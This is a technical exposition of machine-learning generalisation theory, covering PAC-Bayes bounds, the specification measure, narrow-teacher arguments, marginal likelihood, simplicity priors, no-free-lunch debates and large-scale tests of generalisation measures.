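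A posterior that includes hypotheses with training errors can have a divergence below −log P(F). Dziugaite and Roy measured a divergence of 5,144 nats in 2017, but some of their noisy networks misclassified training images, so this figure doesn't estimate −log P(F).

### Why a short code leaves few bad hypotheses

The two terms on the right of the equation are not independent. If −log P(F) is small compared with the number of examples, the specification measure must be close to zero.

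Take n independent training examples with noiseless labels. A hypothesis with test error above ε fits all of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. Let B be the set of hypotheses that fit the training data but have test error above ε. Averaged over training sets, P(B) is the sum over bad hypotheses of their prior probability times their chance of fitting, so it is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, P(B) is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by P(F) gives the bad share of F:

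P(B)/P(F) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ / (δ P(F))

If the right-hand side is b < 1, at least a fraction 1 − b of the fitting hypotheses generalise, so the specification measure is at most −log₂(1 − b) bits.

The bound on the bad share goes from empty to strong over a small range of −ln P(F). With 60,000 examples, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, it drops below 1 when −ln P(F) falls below 1,209 nats, and at 1,000 nats it is below 10⁻⁹⁰. With the 5,000 nats from the earlier worked example, the bound is informative only for error levels above 8%.

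A PAC-Bayes bound on the Gibbs risk limits the average error over F, which is a weaker constraint on individual hypotheses. If the average error is 1%, one fitting hypothesis in ten could still have an error of 10%. The argument above directly limits the share of fitting hypotheses with high error, and that share shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

### A worked example with 128 inputs

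There are 2¹²⁸ functions that label 128 inputs with 0 or 1, and one of them is the target. The learner sees the correct labels of 64 distinct inputs, chosen at random, and δ is 0.05.

Under a uniform prior, each label rules out half of the remaining functions, so P(F) = 2⁻⁶⁴ and encoding the labels takes 64 bits, or 44.4 nats. The binary KL bound adds ln(2√64/0.05) = 5.8 and divides by 64, which gives 0.783. With no training errors, the bound on the error rate is 1 − e^(−0.783) = 0.54, higher than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

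The unseen inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible labellings, and only one matches the target, so 64 bits remain. Allowing up to six errors raises the number of acceptable labellings to about 83 million, or 2^26.3, which leaves 37.7 bits.

| Prior | Bits for the data | PAC-Bayes bound | Bits left, exact target | Bits left, up to 6 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 64 | 0.54 | 64 | 37.7 |
| 2⁻²⁰ on the target, the rest uniform | 20 | 0.26 | About 10⁻¹³ | About 10⁻¹³ |
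| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the target, the rest on its negation | 100 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Moving just under a millionth of the prior (2⁻²⁰) to the target makes it far more probable than all the other functions that fit the data combined. After 64 labels, those functions have a total prior probability of about 2⁻⁶⁴, so the target outweighs them by about 2⁴⁴ to one.

The bound of 0.26 covers all 128 inputs, half of which the learner has already seen. On the unseen inputs alone, it permits an error rate of 53%, so it doesn't rule out a learner that memorises the data and guesses the rest. The bad-share bound is more useful here. A hypothesis that gets at least half of the unseen inputs wrong has an overall error of at least 25%, and such hypotheses make up at most 0.75⁶⁴/(0.05 × 2⁻²⁰), or 21%, of those that fit.

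The last row of the table shows that the converse fails. The target's negation gets every label wrong, so a single example eliminates it, leaving only the target and a specification measure of zero. Yet the labels take 100 bits to encode, more than listing them outright would, and the PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous. A large KL term can mean that the prior was badly wrong about the labels the learner has seen, even if the learner makes no errors on the others.

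Sixty-four independent draws from 128 inputs would usually include repeats, so this example doesn't quite match the theorem's assumptions. The bounds survive because sampling without repeats makes it harder for a bad hypothesis to escape. If a hypothesis is wrong on k inputs, the chance that 64 distinct inputs miss all k is

(64/128) × (63/127) × … × ((65 − k)/(129 − k))

The factors are all at most 1/2 and decrease along the sequence. Their product is never more than (1 − k/128)⁶⁴, the value for independent draws. Using the product instead lowers the 21% figure to about one in 38,000.

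The relevant step in the proof of the PAC-Bayes bound averages exp[n kl(ê‖e)] over training sets. The exponential is a convex function of the number of training errors, and Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that sampling without replacement never raises the average of such a function compared with sampling with replacement. Both arguments require the 64 inputs to be chosen at random, so they give no guarantee if an experimenter picks inputs that look easy.

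### Narrow teachers

P(F) depends on the training labels, but for noiseless labels it has a lower limit that doesn't. Call a hypothesis teacher-equivalent if it agrees with the true function with probability 1 on new inputs, and let p̃ be the prior probability of all such hypotheses together. They fit every training set, so P(F) is at least p̃ and

KL(Q‖P) = −log P(F) ≤ −log p̃

Buzaglo and colleagues, in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use this quantity to show why random networks that fit the data can generalise. (Their text prints the inequality the other way round in one place, but the conclusion they draw from it requires the direction given here.)

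Their basic result assumes that p̃ is below 1/2 and δ below 1/5. If

n > [−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

then a random hypothesis that fits the training data has test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, over both the data and the draw. The proof imagines that guess-and-check draws its list of hypotheses before anyone sees the data. A teacher-equivalent hypothesis probably appears within about ln(2/δ)/p̃ draws, and the search can't continue past it. The learner is therefore choosing from a finite list fixed in advance, and the ordinary union bound requires a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the list's length.

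Buzaglo and colleagues replace 3 ln(2/δ) with 6 ln(2/δ) and conclude that the bad share of F is below δ for all but a fraction δ of training sets. The bad-share bound derived above needs only 2 ln(1/δ) for the same conclusion. At δ = 0.05 the two terms are 22 and 6 nats, a difference that hardly matters if −ln p̃ is in the thousands. Applying Markov's inequality to a bound on the average error would be much worse, because it multiplies the required number of examples by 1/δ.

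#### Redundancy makes the teacher common

The result is useful only if p̃ is reasonably large. A network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and no bias terms has 785,000 weights. If each weight has four possible values, including zero, a uniform prior gives any particular setting of the weights a code length of 1.57 million bits.

Suppose a network with 10 hidden units, the teacher, generates the labels. The larger network, the student, computes the same function if 10 of its units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the other 990 are zero. This fixes 784 × 10 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones, or 8,840 in total. The incoming weights of the other 990 units can take any value, so −log₂ p̃ is at most 17,680 bits, and the theorem guarantees at most 10% error from about 123,000 examples. A union bound over all settings of the student's weights would require nearly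 11 million examples for the same guarantee.

Free weights account for 1.55 million bits of the saving. Swapping hidden units, a more familiar redundancy, multiplies the number of equivalent settings by at most 1,000!, which saves about 8,500 bits. Bernstein and Yue show more generally that counting such permutations gives a useless bound for wide networks, because the number of weights grows faster than the logarithm of the number of permutations.

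A simpler case from Buzaglo and colleagues uses programs in place of networks. Suppose every program is a string of C bits, and the computer ignores whatever follows the first "END". If a τ-bit program computes some function, a uniformly random string computes it with probability at least 2^(−τ), because the later bits can take any value. If the prior were uniform over programs that stop at "END", with no padding, short programs would lose this advantage.

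This also distinguishes the mixture code from the two-part code. Under a uniform prior over padded strings, naming any one string takes C bits, so a learner looking for the most probable string has no reason to prefer one over another. The mixture code adds up the probabilities of all the strings that produce the same function, which gives simple functions short codes because more strings produce them. A description-length calculation on individual weight settings would miss this preference.

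In deeper networks, the units that copy the teacher also need zero weights on their inputs from surplus units in the layer below. With a teacher of width 10 and a student of width 1,000, about 10,000 of the million weights between two of the student's hidden layers are constrained. If each unit also has an adjustable multiplier, setting the multiplier and the bias to zero switches the unit off. The number of constrained parameters then falls to 2,100 and grows by two for each unit added to the student. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that common techniques such as batch normalisation introduce these multipliers.

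#### How narrow the teacher would have to be

Nobody knows the size of the smallest "teacher", a network that labels real photographs correctly, or whether a practical one exists. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore start from known test errors and calculate how small a teacher would have to be for the bound to match them. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 30% error on ImageNet, the teacher would have one-eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights of two bits each. For ResNet-50, with 25% error, it would have 5% of the channels and 159,000 weights. They cannot confirm that either teacher exists, because training such small networks directly may fail even if good weights exist.

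The guarantee also extends to imperfect teachers. If the teacher's test error is e*, the learner accepts networks with training error up to e* + ε, and the bound on their test error becomes e* + 2ε. The number of examples needed then scales with 1/(2ε²) instead of 1/ε. For the small network above, with ε = 0.05, this raises the number from 245,000 to 2.5 million.

In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, Dziugaite and Roy (2025) give a shorter PAC-Bayes proof of the result and a similar one for random draws from Gibbs posteriors. They propose measuring the complexity of data by the minimal size of a teacher. Like the specification measure, this measure describes a task, but it counts the bits needed for the whole function without subtracting what the training set supplies.

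#### Continuous weights and corrupted labels

If weights can take any real value, the settings that copy the teacher exactly usually have zero volume, so p̃ is zero and the argument gives no useful bound. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) avoids this by letting the copied weights vary slightly. It considers networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Strongly negative biases keep the surplus units at zero, so most of the weights attached to them can vary freely. The set of approximate copies therefore has positive volume, which puts a lower limit on P(F).

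The rest of their proof has the same form as the bad-share argument. They divide the volume of bad hypotheses that fit, which shrinks exponentially with n, by the lower limit on the volume of all hypotheses that fit. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, the error is at most wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This formula is not a guide to choosing an architecture, because it rises with the student's depth, whereas Alexander and colleagues proved that greater depth helps random interpolators in matrix factorisation.

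Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt k of the labels. The teacher then no longer fits the data, but a slightly larger network can fit it by adding a narrow spike to the teacher's function at each corrupted input. The proof uses this network only to show that F still has a reasonable volume, and a random network from F need not fit the corrupted labels this way.

Corruption adds roughly Wkd/n to the bound. With 1% of labels corrupted and a student of width 100, W times the corruption rate is 1, so the guarantee is vacuous even before counting constants or logarithms. The theorem shows that random interpolators can tolerate a little corruption in principle, but it doesn't explain how wide networks generalise despite the amount of corruption in ordinary data sets.

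### Exact recovery from real-valued labels

The theorem of Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, under which the specification measure falls to exactly zero, concerns regression, where labels are real numbers. Let D be the dimension of the student's parameter space and T the dimension of the set of parameters that reproduce the true function everywhere. The fall to zero happens, at the latest, when the training set contains

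n = D − T + 1

examples. The theorem requires noiseless labels, a student that can express the true function exactly, and inputs from a continuous distribution. The model must also be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units qualify, but ReLU networks, which have kinks, do not.

Suppose the student is f(x) = abx, with adjustable a and b, and the truth is f(x) = 2x. The parameters form a plane, so D = 2. The correct settings form the curve ab = 2, so T = 1 and, by the theorem, at most two examples are needed. One example with x ≠ 0 is enough here, because it forces ab to equal 2. Adding a third parameter with no effect would raise both D and T by one, so the theorem's bound would still be two.

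The redundancy that makes narrow teachers common also lowers the theorem's bound on the number of examples needed. The earlier network with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, now with tanh units and real-valued weights, has 785,000 parameters. Of these, 776,160 are free once the surplus units have zero outgoing weights. At most 8,841 examples are therefore needed for zero error, one more than the number of constrained weights in the narrow-teacher argument.

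The narrow-teacher theorem required about 123,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most 10%. The gap comes largely from the labels. A two-class label supplies at most one bit, but a real-valued label known with unlimited precision can supply any number of bits, enough to determine a whole weight.

For the same reason, the conversion to PAC-Bayes fails. Under a continuous prior, the parameters that match a real-valued label exactly normally have probability zero. Then P(F) = 0, so the code length and the KL term are both infinite. Yoshida and colleagues have to specify a distribution on the fitting set directly, because they can't divide by P(F) to obtain one. The specification measure under that distribution is zero, but any PAC-Bayes bound that uses −log P(F) is vacuous, as it was for the prior that favoured the target's negation.

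Exact fitting is impossible on a real computer, so the paper also considers parameters within a small distance r of the fitting set. If the student's output changes by at most q per unit change in its parameters, the test loss is at most (qr)² with probability 1 − O(r). The constant in the O(r) term could be large enough to make the result useless at any precision a computer can reach.

### Estimating P(F) for real networks

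Statisticians call P(F) the marginal likelihood, or the Bayesian evidence. Guess-and-check is too slow to measure it except on tiny training sets, so Bernstein and Yue use the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the calculation becomes tractable. In this limit, the outputs of a randomly initialised network on any fixed list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. For two-class problems, P(F) is then the probability that the signs of a Gaussian vector match the training labels.

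1. For each pair of training inputs, compute the covariance of the network's two outputs over random weights. For ReLU networks this has a simple formula that depends on the angle between the inputs and the number of layers.
2. Estimate the probability that a Gaussian vector with these covariances has a positive entry wherever the label is +1 and a negative entry wherever it is −1.
3. Take minus the natural logarithm, and put the result into

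average error over F ≤ [−ln P(F) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

Two extreme cases show how the covariances express inductive bias. If the architecture treats all inputs as unrelated, every labelling is equally likely, so n labels take n bits. If it gives inputs of the same class identical outputs and inputs of different classes opposite outputs, one label determines all the rest, so n labels take one bit in total.

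Bernstein and Yue tested this on MNIST with seven-layer networks. With the true labels, the bounds were non-vacuous and fell as the training set grew, though they were well above the test errors of networks trained by gradient descent. They were lower for telling 0 from 1 than for telling odd digits from even ones. The bounds were vacuous for random labels. The theorem covers the average over random, infinitely wide networks, so its agreement with trained networks of ordinary width is an empirical finding.

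The estimate in step 2 averages an exponential over 10,000 random vectors. Rare vectors for which the exponential is very large may dominate the true average, and a sample can easily miss them. The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average, so the error tends to inflate −ln P(F) and make the bound too loose. Bernstein and Yue also derive a formula that needs no sampling, but it includes a fixed term of n/5 nats. This formula can't give an error bound much below 18%, however well the architecture suits the data.

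Valle-Pérez and Louis ran a broader test in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), using 19 architectures, five image data sets and a range of training-set sizes. Their marginal-likelihood bound tracked differences in test error between data sets and between architectures, including the effect of the type of pooling (a step that condenses neighbouring outputs in a convolutional network). The bound also rose when they corrupted labels, but it did not capture the effects of network width or optimiser. They attribute its success to measuring probability over functions, whereas most earlier bounds used distributions over weights around a single solution.

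They also prove that the bound is optimal up to a constant factor for large training sets, if test error falls as a power of n. The prequential reading suggests why. Suppose the learner's chance of getting label i wrong is small on every input and about c/i^α on average, with α between 0 and 1. The code length is approximately the sum of these average chances, or cn^(1−α)/(1−α) nats. Dividing by n gives the current error rate times 1/(1 − α), so for α = 0.5 the bound is about twice the error. The bound is larger because it includes the higher error rates from when the learner had seen fewer labels.

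Those early mistakes are why choosing between models by marginal likelihood requires care. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) cites a 2016 result by Germain and colleagues that, for bounded likelihoods, some PAC-Bayes bounds improve whenever the marginal likelihood rises. But a better bound doesn't guarantee a better model. In the example with 128 inputs, the uniform prior gives the observed labels a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, and the prior that favours the target's negation gives them 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The marginal likelihood therefore favours the uniform prior by a factor of 2³⁶, even though that prior does no better than chance on each of the 64 unseen inputs and the other predicts them all correctly.

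## Choosing the hypothesis space and the prior

Suppose someone replaced every label in ImageNet with the same output, a list of 1,000 zeros. There would be almost nothing left to learn. Yet if the hypothesis space stays the same, Boopathy and colleagues estimate that this task needs 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits of inductive bias, the figure they give there for the real labels. They get the same figure again when the target is a random function from the space. (Such a function still gives nearly identical images similar outputs, so this isn't the same as tossing a coin for every image.)

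The zero-output task has a second score, 0 bits, under the usual method, which lets hypotheses vary about as quickly as the task requires. A constant target requires no variation, so the space contains only the correct function. Both calculations use the same images and labels.

### Why a uniform prior gives every target the same score

The earlier example with 128 inputs shows why. If a hypothesis fits a target f's labels on the 64 training inputs, flipping its output wherever f disagrees with another target g produces a hypothesis that fits g's labels on the same inputs. The new hypothesis makes the same number of mistakes about g as the original made about f. Flipping again restores the original, so the hypotheses that fit f's labels pair off with those that fit g's. Under a uniform prior, the two targets therefore have the same specification measure. With no errors allowed, it is 64 bits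 for every one of the 2¹²⁸ possible targets, including "always 0".

For functions built from waves, adding g − f to a hypothesis replaces flipping. The match is only approximate, because the addition can push some outputs past the size limit.

Restricting the class of functions breaks this symmetry. Suppose the 128 inputs are the strings of seven binary digits, and the class contains only functions that depend on at most three of the digits. There are fewer than 9,000 of these, and any two differ on at least 16 inputs. If the target is in the class, it is the only function that fits in at least 95% of random samples of 64 inputs, and its specification measure then falls from 64 bits to 0. But if the target is whether an odd number of the seven digits are 1, every function in the class is wrong on exactly half the inputs.

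The 0 bits exclude the roughly 115 bits needed to restrict the hypothesis space from 2¹²⁸ functions to 9,000. A coarser resolution has a similar effect on the ImageNet estimate, because it removes the quickly varying functions before the count begins.

### Uniform weights are not uniform functions

A uniform prior over a network's weights is different from a uniform prior over functions. For example, a single unit with one input x, either 0 or 1, might output 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If w and b are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the output changes with x only when w has the opposite sign to b and is larger in size, which happens a quarter of the time. The two constant functions therefore have probability 3/8 each, and the other two functions 1/8 each.

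Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this effect in a larger network. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings lead to the same function, and a function's prior probability is the probability that weights sampled from the weight distribution produce it.

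Their network had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, so the hypothesis space was the same 2¹²⁸ functions as above. They drew up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a frequency close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under a uniform prior over functions. Each of the 11,800 or so most common functions has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, the prior probability set by hand for the target in the earlier example.

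To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote out each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and computed the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when the string consists of repeated patterns. All the frequent functions had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its shortest Boolean expression. These measures don't fully agree, and the paper leaves open which best captures the regularity of real tasks.

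A general result about input-output maps led them to expect this pattern. For a map that is itself simple to describe, it says that

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃ is an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The inequality limits the probability of complex functions. It doesn't prove that simple functions are common, so the evidence for that has to come from sampling. Ten billion samples can reveal about ten orders of magnitude of variation in probability, and the paper's estimate of 39 orders is an extrapolation.

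In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that the preference for simple functions depends on the architecture. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by the average frequency of their component waves, the average order of their component polynomials, and Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures correlated closely. ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass its nonlinearity, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Width made no difference.

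For comparison, Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies. It adds up waves of fixed frequency, and its random weights set only the size and offset of each wave. The functions it computes with random weights look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they call it practically useless. The ImageNet estimate of 10⁴¹ bits starts from a similar prior, so a large part of that estimate measures the distance between white noise and the functions that ordinary networks compute.

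### When the preference for simplicity is too weak

A prior can make each simple function far more probable than each complex one and still produce mostly complex functions, because there are so many more of them. Suppose that 2^K functions have complexity K, for K from 0 to 127, and that each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−αK). If α = 1, the number of functions at each level cancels the drop in their probability, so every level of complexity is equally likely. Functions of complexity 20 or less then have a combined probability of 16%. If α = 0.9, that probability falls to 0.05%, even though the simplest function is still about 10³³ times as probable as under a uniform prior.

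In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten-layer tanh networks. Raising the standard deviation of the random weights, σ, moves such a network from an ordered regime to a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. At σ = 1 the prior over complexity was nearly flat, as with α = 1. At σ = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but most random networks computed complex functions. An appendix to the paper's 2023 preprint proves that the prior over functions becomes uniform in the fully chaotic limit.

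They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the σ = 8 networks made many more errors than the σ = 1 networks, and on very complex targets both did badly. A learner that chose uniformly among all functions that fit the data did no better than chance.

Starting from large weights can also harm training directly, as Peleg and Hein found, so these results alone don't prove that the prior is responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore also predicted the complexity of the learned functions without any training, by multiplying each network's prior over complexity by the probability that functions of that complexity would fit the data. For both values of σ, the prediction closely matched the complexities of the functions that gradient descent found. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, test error likewise rose with σ and with depth, but those systems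 were too large for the same check.

In another experiment, they restricted the hypothesis space by discarding every learned function above a complexity cap. Errors were lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the cap above that level, the uniform learner's error grew steadily, but the σ = 1 network's error hardly changed. The choice of cap therefore matters a great deal under a uniform prior and much less under a prior that already favours simple functions.

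### The invariance theorem and the size of its constant

Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a prior that doesn't depend on any architecture. It does depend on a programming language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Let K_A(x) and K_B(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print x in two general-purpose languages. Anyone can write an interpreter for B in A, and then run the shortest B program for x through it. If the interpreter takes c bits, including any bits needed to mark where it ends, then

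K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The same argument works with the languages swapped. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, the two complexities differ by at most c for every x, however long.

The constant c is negligible for a long enough string, but it may not be for real data sets. If the interpreter takes one kilobyte, c is 8,000 bits, which is about twice the length of the best prequential code for all 60,000 MNIST labels. In the example with 128 inputs, c is more than 60 times the length of a complete list of a function's outputs. A language could include the command "print the ImageNet labels", and the theorem would still hold, with a large c.

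The constant c doesn't affect the three measures equally. If each hypothesis has prior probability 2^(−K), up to a normalising factor, changing the language changes a mixture code length or a KL divergence by at most about c bits. It can change the specification measure by up to 2c bits, because that measure depends on the ratio of two prior probabilities, P(F and G) and P(F), which can move in opposite directions. The theorem doesn't apply if one of the priors is uniform over functions, because that prior doesn't come from a general-purpose language.

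### Does a simplicity prior escape the no-free-lunch theorems?

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the original theorem with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories, and every prediction rule makes no errors in one of them, one error in three of them, two errors in another three and three errors in the last. If all histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error rate of one half. David Wolpert proved a general version in the 1990s for errors on inputs outside the training set.

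Wolpert concluded that no learning algorithm is better than another without further assumptions. Critics objected that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert agreed that this non-uniformity is why some algorithms do better in practice, but said it doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because for any two algorithms, as many of the possible non-uniform priors favour the first as the second. Anyone who prefers one algorithm therefore has to show that the true prior suits it.

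*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proposes replacing the uniform prior with one based on Kolmogorov complexity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, give the empirical case for doing so. They first prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If n labels are uniformly random over C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average cross-entropy on them of at least

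ln C − (ln 2/n) [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c]

With 60,000 labels, ten classes, δ = 0.05 and a classifier that takes 3,000 bits to describe, this is 2.27 nats if we ignore c, compared with 2.30 for guessing. If c were 8,000 bits, the 2.27 would fall to 2.18.

Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of a collection of tabular data sets well below the length of a uniform code, so those labels are almost certainly not uniformly random. They also fed tables about subjects such as airline delays into convolutional networks designed for images, and still obtained informative generalisation bounds. Language models preferred simple sequences even with random weights. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share a bias towards simplicity, so one flexible learner with the same bias can handle many of them.

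This is strong evidence against the uniform distribution as a description of the problems people work on. It doesn't refute Wolpert's argument, because compressing the training labels implies nothing about the unseen ones without a further assumption. A function can be 0 on all 64 training inputs and patternless on the other 64. The success of simple rules on past test sets makes such a function seem unlikely, but expecting that success to continue is itself an inductive inference. Past test sets are also a biased sample, because people tend to publish data sets on which learning works.

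Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert's uniform distribution over learning problems needs a justification as much as any other distribution does, because it is equivalent to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones. Wolpert also gives equal weight to all possible priors, but this only makes the same assumption one level up. Without that assumption, one can prove only the weaker theorem that every rule from data to predictions fails on some problem where another rule succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take a hypothesis space as input as well as data. Theory can show that such an algorithm does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in whatever space the user supplies. The user has to justify the space from knowledge of the problem, not from a general claim about the universe.

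Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. If a class has a small VC dimension, training error is close to test error for every hypothesis in it. A learner that uses a class too simple for the problem will therefore see a high training error and can try another class. "Simple" here describes a whole class. Rewriting the hypotheses in other terms leaves the VC dimension of the class unchanged, but it can change the complexity of a single hypothesis, as when a change of coordinates turns a wavy curve into a straight line. Counting parameters is also unreliable, since the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension when used as classifiers.

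To use many classes at once, the learner gives each class a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. It then minimises training error plus a penalty proportional to

√( [VC dimension of the class − ln(weight) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

The guarantee holds for any weights fixed in advance, but the penalty includes −ln(weight), which is the code length of the class in nats. So a prior is still necessary, and the argument doesn't determine which one to use.

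Wolpert's argument shows that logic alone cannot select a prior, but this matters less for measuring inductive bias than for justifying induction. A PAC-Bayes bound is valid under any prior fixed in advance, and a poor prior only makes it loose. A code length is likewise correct for the code that produced it. The choice of prior matters most for the specification measure, because it changes what is being measured. Under a uniform prior over functions, the result is how much bias a learner needs in a world without patterns, while under a simplicity prior it is how much the learner needs beyond a preference for simplicity.

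### Reporting, sharing and varying the reference

The choice of reference should depend on the question. To measure what training adds to an architecture, one can use that architecture with random weights as the prior. Measuring the combined effect of all of a designer's choices requires a broader space that doesn't favour any one architecture. If the aim is a guarantee, even a prior trained on other examples is acceptable, although the bound then doesn't count the information the prior gained from those examples.

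A published measurement of inductive bias needs enough detail for someone else to reconstruct the reference. This includes the frequency limit and the distribution of the coefficients for a space of waves; the architecture and the distribution of the weights for a network; and the compressor and the order in which it reads the outputs for a complexity measure. The scale of a network's weights hardly matters with ReLU units, but with tanh units, "a ten-layer network" could mean a flat prior over complexity or one dominated by complex functions, depending on that scale.

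Comparisons between tasks require the same hypothesis space. The 2023 estimates set the frequency limit separately for each task, so the gap of fifteen orders of magnitude between the estimates for MNIST and SVHN is partly due to their different hypothesis spaces. If both tasks used MNIST's limit, the gap would be about two orders of magnitude.

Anyone unsure which of several priors to use can mix them. An equal mixture of ten priors gives a mixture code length at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits longer than the best of the ten, and the same limit applies to the KL divergence. The specification measure has no such limit, because the mixture gives most influence to whichever prior best predicted the training labels. In the example with 128 inputs, the measure is 64 bits under the uniform prior, 0 under the prior that favoured the target's negation, and 36 under an equal mixture of the two.

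It is therefore better to recompute the specification measure under several hypothesis spaces and priors and check whether the tasks stay in the same order. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Omniglot kept their order when the hypothesis space changed from waves to a kernel and then to trained networks, which is reasonable support for the order but not for the totals. The rank of zero-output ImageNet, however, depends on the prior. It ties with the real task under a uniform prior over waves, but would be far easier under a prior that strongly favours constant functions.

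## Checking whether a measure tracks generalisation

A PAC-Bayes bound can be valid and still rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose one network has a test error of 5% and a bound of 20%, and another has a test error of 6% and a bound of 15%. Both bounds hold, but the network with the lower bound has the higher test error. Researchers who want to explain generalisation therefore test whether a measure rises and falls with the generalisation gap (test error minus training error). They train many networks with different architectures and settings, compute the measure and the gap for each, and compare the two rankings.

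### Ten thousand convolutional networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, on more than 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Repeat runs and a second data set, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

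Training stopped for each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. The experiments excluded data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with augmentation generalise better but often can't reach that loss, so a measure could score well just by detecting augmentation.

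Kendall's τ compares the ranking of networks by a measure with their ranking by generalisation gap. It is the share of pairs of networks in which the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A perfect measure scores 1 and an irrelevant one scores 0.

A high τ can be misleading. A measure based only on a network's depth, with ties broken at random, would score 0.362 in these experiments. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averaged over the groups and over the seven settings. They call this average Ψ, and the depth-only measure scores 0.11 on it.

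| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The PAC-Bayes measure compares the size of the weights with how much random noise they can tolerate before training error reaches 10%. The sharpness measures use the most damaging change to the weights instead of random noise. All three did better than most of the other measures, but the PAC-Bayes measure's τ of 0.293 means it ordered only 65% of pairs correctly. It did well when the learning rate varied (τ = 0.705) and slightly worse than chance when dropout or width varied.

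A further test checked whether a measure still helps predict the generalisation gap when the experimenter already knows up to two of the settings. The PAC-Bayes measure removed at least 2.3% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger gap, and the scaled sharpness measure removed at least 5.4%. The true gap, with noise of 5 percentage points added, removed 5.0%. The spectral norm bound removed 3.6%, more than the PAC-Bayes measure, because the test ignores whether a measure rises or falls as the gap grows.

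### Failures that averages hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that a measure can do well on average and still fail completely in some cases. They changed one setting at a time, trained ten networks before the change and ten after, and counted how often a measure wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. They tested 24 measures with 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and discarded changes in the gap too small to distinguish from noise.

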